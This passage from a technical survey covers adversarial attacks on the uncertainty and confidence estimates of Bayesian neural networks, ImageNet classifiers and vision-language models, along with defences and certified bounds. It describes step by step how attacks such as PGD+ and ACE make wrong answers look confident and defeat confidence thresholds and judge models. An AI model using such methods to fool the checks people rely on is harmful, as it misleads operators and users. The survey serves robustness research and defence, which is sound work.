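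The HMC networks ended near chance. On MNIST they scored 47.2%, with a reported error of about 2 points, so the difference from 50% is small, although Feng and colleagues describe the networks as worse than random. A detector at chance is still useless, but it does not accept the attacker's images more often than clean ones.

A single gradient step was often not enough to lower the scores much. On CIFAR-10, FGSM left them between 73% and 78%, only slightly below their starting values. Anyone who tested these networks with FGSM alone would have concluded that their uncertainty was fairly robust.

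These results also qualify the asymmetry that Arce and colleagues found. Lowering the entropy of unfamiliar images may need a larger budget than raising the entropy of digits, but with enough budget it succeeds almost completely against three of the four inference methods.

### Detecting manipulated images

The second test used manipulated images as the bad half. The attacker has to make the network predict a wrong label with low uncertainty. Feng and colleagues designed an attack called PGD+ for this. Its first 40 steps push the image away from the label the BNN predicts, so the attacker doesn't need the true label. The next 40 steps start from the result and lower the predictive entropy, while staying within the budget around the original image. In their trials, this worked better than using all 80 steps to attack either accuracy alone or a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

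Each cell of the table gives the average selective accuracy, in per cent, first under plain PGD, which ignores uncertainty, and then under PGD+.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2 / 60.2 | 47.7 / 41.3 | not trained |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 / 27.3 | 31.9 / 28.9 | 22.9 / 19.7 |
| Mean-field VI | 35.3 / 20.3 | 30.7 / 24.9 | 19.8 / 19.9 |
| Function-space VI | 38.8 / 17.5 | 30.9 / 24.2 | 20.8 / 20.1 |

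Plain PGD accounts for most of the attacks' effect, even though it doesn't target uncertainty. It keeps raising the loss after the predicted label has changed, and the loss on the correct label is highest when the network assigns very high probability to a wrong one. The manipulated image therefore ends up far from the boundary between classes, where entropy is low. FGSM takes only one step and often stops near the boundary, where entropy is high, so the detectors detected many of its images.

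This explains why some early studies reported that Bayesian uncertainty detects attacks. Other early studies had simpler faults. Feng and colleagues re-examined a 2018 study by Smith and Gal, which used Monte Carlo dropout on photographs of cats and dogs and compared manipulated images with randomly noisy ones. The code clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although the pixels ran from 0 to 255, so all the noisy images looked alike and the network's uncertainty about them was very low. The manipulated images seemed uncertain by comparison. After Feng and colleagues corrected this and two other errors, detection was no better than random, and epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty.

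### The HMC result on MNIST

HMC on MNIST scored 60.2% under PGD+, which is 10 points above chance and about 29% of the way from chance to a perfect detector. This contradicts Feng and colleagues' claim that all methods fail and come quite close to the minimum score, though they acknowledge in their discussion that the other methods were less robust than HMC.

The score is still too low for practical use. Averaged over all thresholds, four in ten accepted answers were wrong. On Fashion-MNIST, the HMC network fell below chance, at 41.3%. HMC therefore did better than the approximations on both datasets but kept some ability to detect attacks on only one of them.

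One explanation is that HMC represents the posterior more faithfully. The predictions of its sampled networks may differ more on a manipulated image, and PGD+ then has to make them all agree. If this is right, better inference gives some protection.

The attack may also have been weaker against HMC. Each step used 10 posterior samples, while the evaluation used 100. Because entropy is concave, the average of 10 networks' predictions has lower entropy, on average, than the average of 100, and the gap grows when the networks disagree more. An attacker who uses 10 networks at a time may therefore underestimate the entropy. Feng and colleagues also left out AutoAttack because gradient attacks had already broken every BNN, but those attacks had not broken the HMC network's uncertainty on MNIST.

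The HMC training details add to the doubt. The appendix describes a network trained on 10,000 MNIST images that is around 96% accurate, but the main results give an accuracy of 99.3%. A network trained on fewer images should have more epistemic uncertainty, which could itself make manipulated images easier to detect. A fair comparison would use the same training data for all four methods and attack HMC with more samples per step and starting points taken from an ordinary network. Feng and colleagues used such starting points against the cats-and-dogs network and reduced its accuracy to 2%.

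### Damaging confidence without changing labels

An operator who monitors accuracy might notice the attacks described so far, because they add wrong answers or may change labels. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, keep every predicted label the same. Their attack, ACE, lowers the confidence of correct answers and raises the confidence of wrong ones. For each image it works as follows:

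1. Compute the sign of the gradient of the network's confidence in its predicted label.
2. Take one step of size ε against the gradient if the label is correct, or along it if the label is wrong.
3. If the step changes the label, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times.

They measured the damage as the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. The table gives this average, in per cent, for white-box attacks on networks that classify ImageNet photographs. The attack budgets are in the max-norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

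| Model and confidence measure | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0, top class probability | 6.9 | 29.2 | 55.3 |
| ResNet50, top class probability | 7.0 | 26.9 | 55.5 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet50s, averaged probability | 6.3 | 13.4 | 51.1 |
| MobileNetV2, entropy over 30 dropout passes | 9.5 | 34.3 | 62.3 |

EfficientNetB0 classified 77.67% of the images correctly both before and after the attack. With an error rate of e = 22.3%, the worst possible ranking puts every wrong answer ahead of every correct one, and the average error among accepted answers is then

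e + e × ln(1/e) = 55.8%

The attack reached 55.3%, so it reversed the ranking almost completely. If a user had accepted only the most confident 20% of the answers, almost all of those answers would have been wrong.

These perturbations are very small because ACE reduces ε when a label changes. The average step on EfficientNetB0 was 0.0026, about two thirds of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Saving the altered image in that format would round the perturbation, so the white-box figures apply most directly to an attacker who can feed unrounded pixel values to the network.

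Averaging over several networks helped only against the smallest perturbation budgets. At ε = 0.0005, the attack degraded the ensemble of ten much less than a single ResNet50, and larger ensembles did better than smaller ones. At ε = 0.005, the advantage had nearly disappeared. Dropout did not help in the white-box tests.

Galil and El-Yaniv also found that attacking the uncertainty measure directly was often not the most effective approach. For MobileNetV2 with dropout, they attacked the variance of the class probabilities over 10 passes, a measure of epistemic uncertainty. At ε = 0.005, this raised the average error to 45%, while attacking the top class probability of the same network with dropout switched off raised it to 62%. A tester who tried only the direct attack would therefore overestimate the protection. Yuan and colleagues found something similar for label accuracy, as attacking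 an ordinary imitation network worked better than following the BNN's own gradients.

SelectiveNet, a network trained to reject inputs, was also vulnerable. It has a separate output that determines whether the network answers. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as its base, the attack raised the error rate among accepted answers from 0.12% to 8.0%.

ACE needs the correct labels, which an attacker often lacks. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to supply them. They also note that some attackers care only about the model's decision, not whether it is correct. For example, someone who wants a lender to lose money can raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

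Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, use separate attacks to lower and raise a classifier's confidence. The underconfidence attack brings the top two class probabilities together, and the overconfidence attack pushes the top probability towards 1. Both keep the predicted label, and neither requires the true one. In the worst case, an attacker who knows the true labels combines the two. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can then reach 1 − q/K for a classifier with accuracy q and K classes, which is 0.992 for 80% accuracy and 100 classes. They report that the attacks seriously distorted confidence on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, even when the attacker could only send queries.

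### Larger and newer models

In the most thorough recent test, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models that answer questions about images. The models had 2 to 12 billion parameters, and the test used three sets of questions. They changed only the image, by at most 8/255 in max norm, and required the full text of the answer to stay identical. They also saved each altered image in 8-bit format and checked the answer again, which rules out the rounding problem.

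The attack targeted seven confidence scores read from inside the models, such as the probability of the answer's words or the output of a small classifier trained on the model's internal signals. A score's quality was measured as the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The median quality of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83 without an attack. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, the median fell to 0.09 or lower for every model and question set. Of the 84 combinations of model, question set and score, 83 fell below chance.

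An attacker who doesn't know which answers are correct can still lower the model's confidence where it is high and raise it where it is low. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this on two of the seven scores, which fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. Roughly the best this attack can do is reverse the original ranking, which would turn a score of 0.78 into 0.22. The reversal therefore does more harm when the confidence was more informative to begin with.

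They then simulated a system with a fixed threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made it accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, on a test set in which half the answers were correct, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. When the attack targeted the system's own confidence score, accepted answers were less accurate than if the system had accepted everything, for all four models and all three question sets.

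Using a second model to judge the answer helped only when the attacker had no access to that model. Its average score was 0.66 on unaltered images and 0.57 on images made to fool the first model. It fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the second model's score, and to 0.29 with access to its gradients.

Two other recent studies found that attacks distort confidence, although these attacks also changed the answers. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, under three strong attacks with a budget of only 1/255. Both accuracy and predictive entropy fell on most of the 16 datasets, the same pattern of confident errors that Feng and colleagues saw with plain PGD. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that altered prompts reduced the confidence that language models express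 in words by up to 30% on average.

The vulnerability therefore extends beyond small networks and handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs, where ACE defeated ensembles and dropout, and to models with billions of parameters. Failure on MNIST was already informative, because MNIST is an easy dataset on which defences often look better than they do elsewhere.

HMC's partial resistance is harder to extrapolate because Feng and colleagues observed it only in a small network, and the tests on larger models did not involve a posterior sampled with HMC. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested only scores that need a single answer from the model, not methods that compare several sampled answers, which are the closest counterpart to averaging over a posterior. Their attack also needs the model's gradients and did not transfer between models. On long answers, some of the internal scores in two of the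 four models stayed above chance, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not explain why those models resisted.

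## Defences and guarantees for Bayesian predictions

Arce and colleagues followed their attack paper with one on defences, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*. They treat the attacker's change to the input as random because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect.

### The attacker as a random channel

They model the attacker as a channel, a probability distribution c(x′|x,γ) over the altered input x′ given the clean input x. The channel can depend on the parameters γ because the attacker may know the model. The simplest channel adds normal noise to every input. A more realistic one applies a gradient attack and then adds noise, or picks at random from several attacks.

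The reactive defence leaves training unchanged. When an input x′ arrives, the model infers which clean inputs could have led to it and averages its predictions for them:

π(y|x′,D) = E_γ[ E_{x|x′,γ}[π(y|x,γ)] ]

The inner average requires a distribution over clean inputs. Arce and colleagues use the training inputs themselves. For posterior sample γₛ, training input xᵢ gets the weight

w_si = c(x′|xᵢ,γₛ) / Σₖ c(x′|xₖ,γₛ)

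so the model predicts from the training inputs that the attack could most plausibly have turned into x′. The offline version of this defence counts all posterior samples equally. The online version gives more weight to the samples under which x′ is more likely. Methods that clean an input before classifying it are called purification.

The proactive defence changes the training. Each training point keeps its label, but its likelihood becomes an average over attacks:

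∫ π(y|x′,γ) c(x′|x,γ) dx′

The posterior now gives more weight to parameter values that predict the right label from altered inputs. After training, the model predicts in the usual way, with the usual amount of computation.

Arce and colleagues prove with a linear model that the two defences give different predictions even with the same channel. Suppose that x has mean 0 and variance 1, that y is 2x plus noise of known variance 1, and that the channel adds noise of variance 1 to x. With unlimited clean training data, the predictions for an observed input of 2 are as follows.

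| Model | Predicted mean | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4 | 1 |
| Reactive | 2 | 3 |
| Proactive | 2.7 | 1 |

If inputs pass through this channel, the reactive prediction is exactly right. Its variance is higher because the clean input is unknown. The proactive defence shrinks the coefficient from 2 to 1.34 but adds no uncertainty about the clean input, so its prediction is overconfident. For an unaltered input, only the undefended model's prediction is right.

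### Training on simulated attacks

Variational training with the proactive likelihood requires the logarithm of an average over attacks, which sampling estimates with a bias. Arce and colleagues avoid this with Jensen's inequality,

log E[π(y|x′,γ)] ≥ E[log π(y|x′,γ)]

and maximise the right-hand side, whose gradient they can estimate without bias.

They present this as a computational convenience, but it probably also strengthens the defence. The gradient of the left-hand side weights each simulated attack by the probability the model still gives to the correct label. If two attacks leave that probability at 0.9 and 0.1, the more damaging one gets a tenth of the total weight, compared with half on the right-hand side.

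Standard adversarial training trains a network on the worst altered version of each input that an attack can find. It is the limiting case of the proactive defence in which the channel always returns the worst-case input and a single best parameter value under a flat prior replaces the posterior.

Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, corresponds to a limit of the reactive defence. The channel is normal noise, all clean inputs are equally likely beforehand, and there is again a single parameter value. The inferred clean input is then normally distributed around x′, so the model averages its predictions over noisy copies of x′. (It averages probabilities, whereas the original method counts votes.)

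### Tests at a budget of 2

Arce and colleagues tested the defences on BNNs trained with VI, using an L2 budget of 2, four times the largest budget in their earlier attacks on digits. The table shows results on MNIST before and after 50 steps of PGD. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p for the correct label, so it also penalises confident errors.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | NLL, clean | NLL, PGD |
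|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Proactive, mixed attacks | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Proactive, learned attacker | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Online purification | 0.89 | 0.81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| Offline purification | 0.87 | 0.77 | 10.18 | 10.71 |

The mixed-attack channel adds only noise 40% of the time, and otherwise takes a single gradient step of length 1 against one of three losses. The defence held up fairly well against an attack with twice the budget and many more steps than any it was trained on. The learned attacker is a second network that produces random perturbations and trains in alternation with the classifier. Including clean inputs in this training was essential, because without them the method reached only 59% accuracy on clean digits.

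The figure for standard adversarial training is a weak baseline because Arce and colleagues used single-step attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained against many-step PGD. The comparison does show the value of randomness. With clean inputs making up half of the training data in both cases, training on single-step attacks gave 67% accuracy under PGD with added noise and 14% without it.

Some of the damage appears in the NLL but not in the accuracy. A model that gave each digit a probability of 10% would have an NLL of log 10 ≈ 2.30, and every model in the table did worse than that under PGD. Online purification did worse even on clean digits, although it classified 89% of them correctly. If its errors account for nearly all of the loss, it typically gave the correct label a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ when it was wrong. Arce and colleagues attribute its lower clean accuracy to oversmoothed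 predictions, but oversmoothing would bring the NLL close to 2.30, not above it.

On the wine data, the undefended network's error rose from 0.75 to 22.47 under their version of PGD+. With the learned attacker, it rose only from 0.79 to 0.96, and the NLL from 1.22 to 1.40. But a model that ignored the measurements and always predicted the average score would do slightly better under attack. Wine scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9, so this model would have an error of about 0.9 and an NLL of about 1.3, and no attack could change either.

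The defences did not help on every dataset. On the Californian housing data, PGD raised the undefended network's error from 0.20 to 0.43, but the network trained on mixed attacks reached 0.52. Standard adversarial training was far worse, with an error of 1.69 under PGD and 3.82 under PGD+.

Purification is also slow. With five posterior samples and 100 training images, it took about 2.5 seconds per digit instead of 1.6 milliseconds. For the small regression problems, the slowdown was only about fivefold. Its robustness also needs checking because its error on the wine data was slightly lower under a single-step attack (1.07) than without one (1.11). This could mean that the attack had no useful gradient to follow. Attacking through an ordinary network, as Feng and colleagues recommend, would help to test this.

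### Attacks missing from the tests

Arce and colleagues used four attacks: a single gradient step, 50-step PGD, an attack that raises predictive entropy, and PGD+. They did not include their own KL-based distribution attack or a point attack with a chosen target.

Their PGD+ also differs from the original by Feng and colleagues, because its second half raises the entropy of wrong answers instead of lowering it. This probably explains why the undefended network kept 53% accuracy on MNIST under PGD+ but only 6% under plain PGD. The results therefore provide little evidence about attackers who want confident errors.

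One test covers uncertainty in both directions. Arce and colleagues mixed digits with images of clothing, raised the predictive entropy for the digits, lowered it for the clothing, and then rejected the more uncertain half of the images. The two proactive defences kept higher accuracy than purification at every budget. This is the best evidence that they protect a model's uncertainty, although the attacker was not aiming for a full target distribution.

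### Robust posteriors for linear regression

The section on point attacks gave a formula for the largest squared error that a change of size δ can cause in linear regression, so the defender can train against this error without simulating attacks. For an L2 budget and normal noise, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* divides the error by 2σ² to get the worst-case loss for each coefficient vector θ, up to an additive constant. The robust posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−total worst-case loss). It favours shorter coefficient vectors, which limit how far an attacker can move the prediction. This posterior is no longer normal, so the researchers sample from it with HMC.

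With δ = 0.1, the robust posterior had a lower worst-case NLL than the ordinary posterior on all seven datasets tested, but the gains were small. The largest was on the abalone data, where the worst-case NLL fell from 1.254 to 1.218 while the clean NLL rose from 1.159 to 1.173. On the wine data, the worst-case NLL fell from 1.270 to 1.263, a difference about the size of the reported error.

The paper also gives PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a model's expected loss on new data. Let r be the average worst-case loss on the n training points and R its expected value on new data. With probability at least 1 − β, for a posterior q,

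E_q[R] ≤ E_q[r] + (KL(q‖prior) + log(1/β))/n + ψ

The middle term grows as the posterior moves away from the prior and shrinks as data accumulate. The last term, ψ, measures how variable the loss can be.

These bounds allow a different perturbation for each sampled θ, whereas a real attacker must choose one input for the whole posterior. The loss of the averaged prediction is also never higher than the average loss. The bounds therefore cover attacks that try to raise the negative log-likelihood of the posterior predictive distribution as well.

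The bounds are too loose to be useful in practice. In the paper's formulas, ψ does not shrink with more data. With the settings of its synthetic test (a mean squared input length of 1 and δ = 0.1), ψ is about 7.6, whereas a model that knew the true coefficients would have a clean NLL of 0.32. The formula for ψ also contains the length of the true coefficient vector, which is unknown for real data. The paper acknowledges that the bounds may appear conservative.

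### Penalising drift in a Dirichlet output

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, defend a classifier's reported uncertainty directly. Their method, evidential adversarial training, uses a single network with no posterior over its weights. The network outputs the parameters α₁, …, α_K of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is α_k/S, where S is the sum of the parameters. A larger S means a more certain prediction. For example, (18, 1, 1) and (180, 10, 10) give the same predicted probabilities, but the second represents much more evidence for them.

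During training, PGD searches for the altered image that changes log α_k the most, and the loss penalises that change. If no log α_k changes by more than ρ, then S changes by at most a factor of e^ρ and each class probability by at most a factor of e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, a probability changes by at most about 22% of its original value.

The main tests of the method used CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack with a max-norm budget of 8/255. Accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, rose from 70.29% for the best earlier method to 71.84%. The share of all images that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all rejection thresholds, fell from 7.68% to 6.52%.

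Part of that second improvement reflects higher accuracy. At an error rate e, the lowest possible score is e²/2, which requires a perfect ranking of errors by uncertainty. Under attack, with the basic image augmentation, the earlier method had 55.85% accuracy and scored 11.26%, against a minimum of 9.7%. The new method had 55.38% accuracy and scored 10.70%, against a minimum of 10.0%. The new method roughly halved the excess over the minimum, which is due to poor ranking, although its accuracy under attack was slightly lower.

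When Sournac and colleagues penalised drift in the predicted probabilities instead of their logarithms, the averaged score in one setting worsened from 6.67% to 10.43%. They also found that some earlier defences raised accuracy under attack but worsened the uncertainty ranking, so a defender who measures only accuracy could choose the wrong method.

The main limitation is again the choice of attacks, because AutoAttack and PGD are aimed at changing labels, not at making wrong answers look certain. The training also reduces only the drift that PGD finds, and a better search might find more.

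### Certified bounds

A certificate covers every input within the budget, whatever attack the adversary uses. Bayesian linear regression with known noise has exact certificates, such as the limit on the shift in the mean given in the section on point attacks. The variance also has a limit, which is 1 + (‖x‖ + ε)²/11 in the earlier example with ten training points. A budget of 1 can therefore raise the variance there from 1.03 to at most 1.22.

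In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues compute bounds for a BNN numerically. They take a box containing every input within a max-norm budget and a box of weights around a posterior sample, then pass both through the network as intervals. If a weight lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and its input between 0.4 and 0.6, their product lies between 0.76 and 1.26. Adding these intervals layer by layer gives limits on the output for every combination of input and weights in the two boxes.

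The last step is to average over the posterior. If the weight boxes J₁, J₂, … do not overlap, the averaged probability of class c is at least

Σᵢ P(Jᵢ) · (lowest probability of c in Jᵢ)

because the uncovered part of the posterior contributes at least zero. Suppose the boxes hold 90% of the posterior and the correct class never falls below 0.8 inside them. The averaged probability is then at least 0.72 for every allowed input, and no attack can change the label.

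Such bounds on the averaged prediction differ from bounds on the share of sampled networks that withstand every attack, because each network might have its own damaging input even when no single input fools the average. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* estimates the share of robust networks by sampling networks and verifying them one at a time. Its simpler sample-size formula requires 738 networks for an estimate within 0.05 of the true share with 95% confidence. The estimate can still fall outside that margin, whereas the bound from the weight boxes always holds.

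### From labels to uncertainty

The same calculation can certify uncertainty, because an upper limit on every class probability keeps the prediction uncertain. If an attacker cannot raise either class probability of a two-class model above 0.8, the predictive entropy cannot fall below 0.50. Wicker, Patane and colleagues used this threshold for a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with images of digits and clothing as unfamiliar inputs. At very small attack budgets, they could certify uncertainty for many more of the digits than of the clothing.

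Lower bounds on a model's predictions protect familiar inputs, and for classifiers they also limit how closely an attacker can match a target distribution. If the first class in a two-class model keeps a probability of at least 0.9 under attack, an attacker who wants a 50–50 prediction cannot reduce the KL divergence from that target below 0.51.

For regression networks, these methods bound only the predicted mean, which limits point attacks on the mean but not attacks on the variance. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) note in *BNN-DP* that their method extends to other functions of the output for which linear bounds are available. Bounding the squared output this way would also bound the variance, but they did not test this.

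### How far certification reaches

Weight boxes work less well for larger networks. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has about 80,000 weights. If the weights are independent and normal, a box extending four standard deviations either side of each mean contains only 0.7% of the posterior. A box extending five standard deviations contains 96%, but the wider intervals make the output bounds much looser.

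*Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) cuts the posterior off at three standard deviations to avoid the tails. Its MNIST tests used max-norm budgets of 0.025 for one-layer BNNs and 0.001 for two-layer ones. Adams and colleagues handle the full normal posterior without weight boxes. They work backwards from the output, averaging over one layer's weights at a time and enclosing the result between piecewise linear functions. On Fashion-MNIST, their certified lower bounds were on average 93% better than the 2021 method's, and the computation was about 1,000 times faster. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) concerns the other quantity, the share of sampled networks that are robust.

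Training for certification helps more than better bounds alone. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Chen and colleagues, 2021) puts the interval bound into the likelihood, so that the posterior gives more probability to weights with good worst-case predictions. This certified up to 75% of MNIST test images and 73% of Fashion-MNIST images at a budget of 0.1, and 50% of CIFAR-10 images at 1/255. On MNIST, the certified share was zero after ordinary training and after training on PGD attacks. The coding errors that Feng and colleagues found affect the PGD figures in this line of work but not the certificates, which do not rely on an attack.

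With this kind of training, Wicker, Patane and colleagues obtained useful bounds for a four-layer network on 128 × 128-pixel X-rays, but they could not certify any uncertainty at 224 × 224 pixels. For a three-class traffic-sign network, the guarantees held only for attack budgets up to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The usual budget for colour photographs, 8/255, is about 30 times larger.

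### Simpler safeguards

In their attack paper, Arce and colleagues also suggest less demanding measures, starting with protecting the covariates that most influence the prediction. In a linear model, an attacker can then shift the mean only through the remaining covariates. With coefficients of −1 and 2, independently verifying the second input reduces the largest shift from 2.24ε to ε.

This protects the variance much less. In the example with ten training points, moving only the first input by 2 can still raise the variance from 1.03 to 1.55. The unrestricted attack that kept the mean fixed reached 1.58 with a move of the same length. With only two inputs, the restricted attacker can no longer keep the mean fixed, but with more inputs it could. A defender who cares about uncertainty should therefore also verify the inputs along which the training data are sparse.

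Reducing collinearity removes some of these sparse directions. In the earlier example of two covariates with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, moving 2 units across the narrow band of data raised the predictive variance by about 50%. If the defender drops one covariate, moving the other 2 units from the centre raises the predictive variance by only 0.6%.

But dropping a covariate also removes a way to detect the attack. The altered input lies 20 standard deviations outside the band, so a simple check for unusual combinations of covariate values would catch it. The higher variance is also the correct response to such an input. Keeping both covariates and checking that they agree seems better when the second is cheap to measure.

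Keeping the model secret is the weakest of these measures. The gray-box tests suggest that secrecy protects the variance better than the mean, and an attacker who can query the model can train an imitation of it. Secrecy can make an attack take more work, but a defender cannot measure how much protection it gives.
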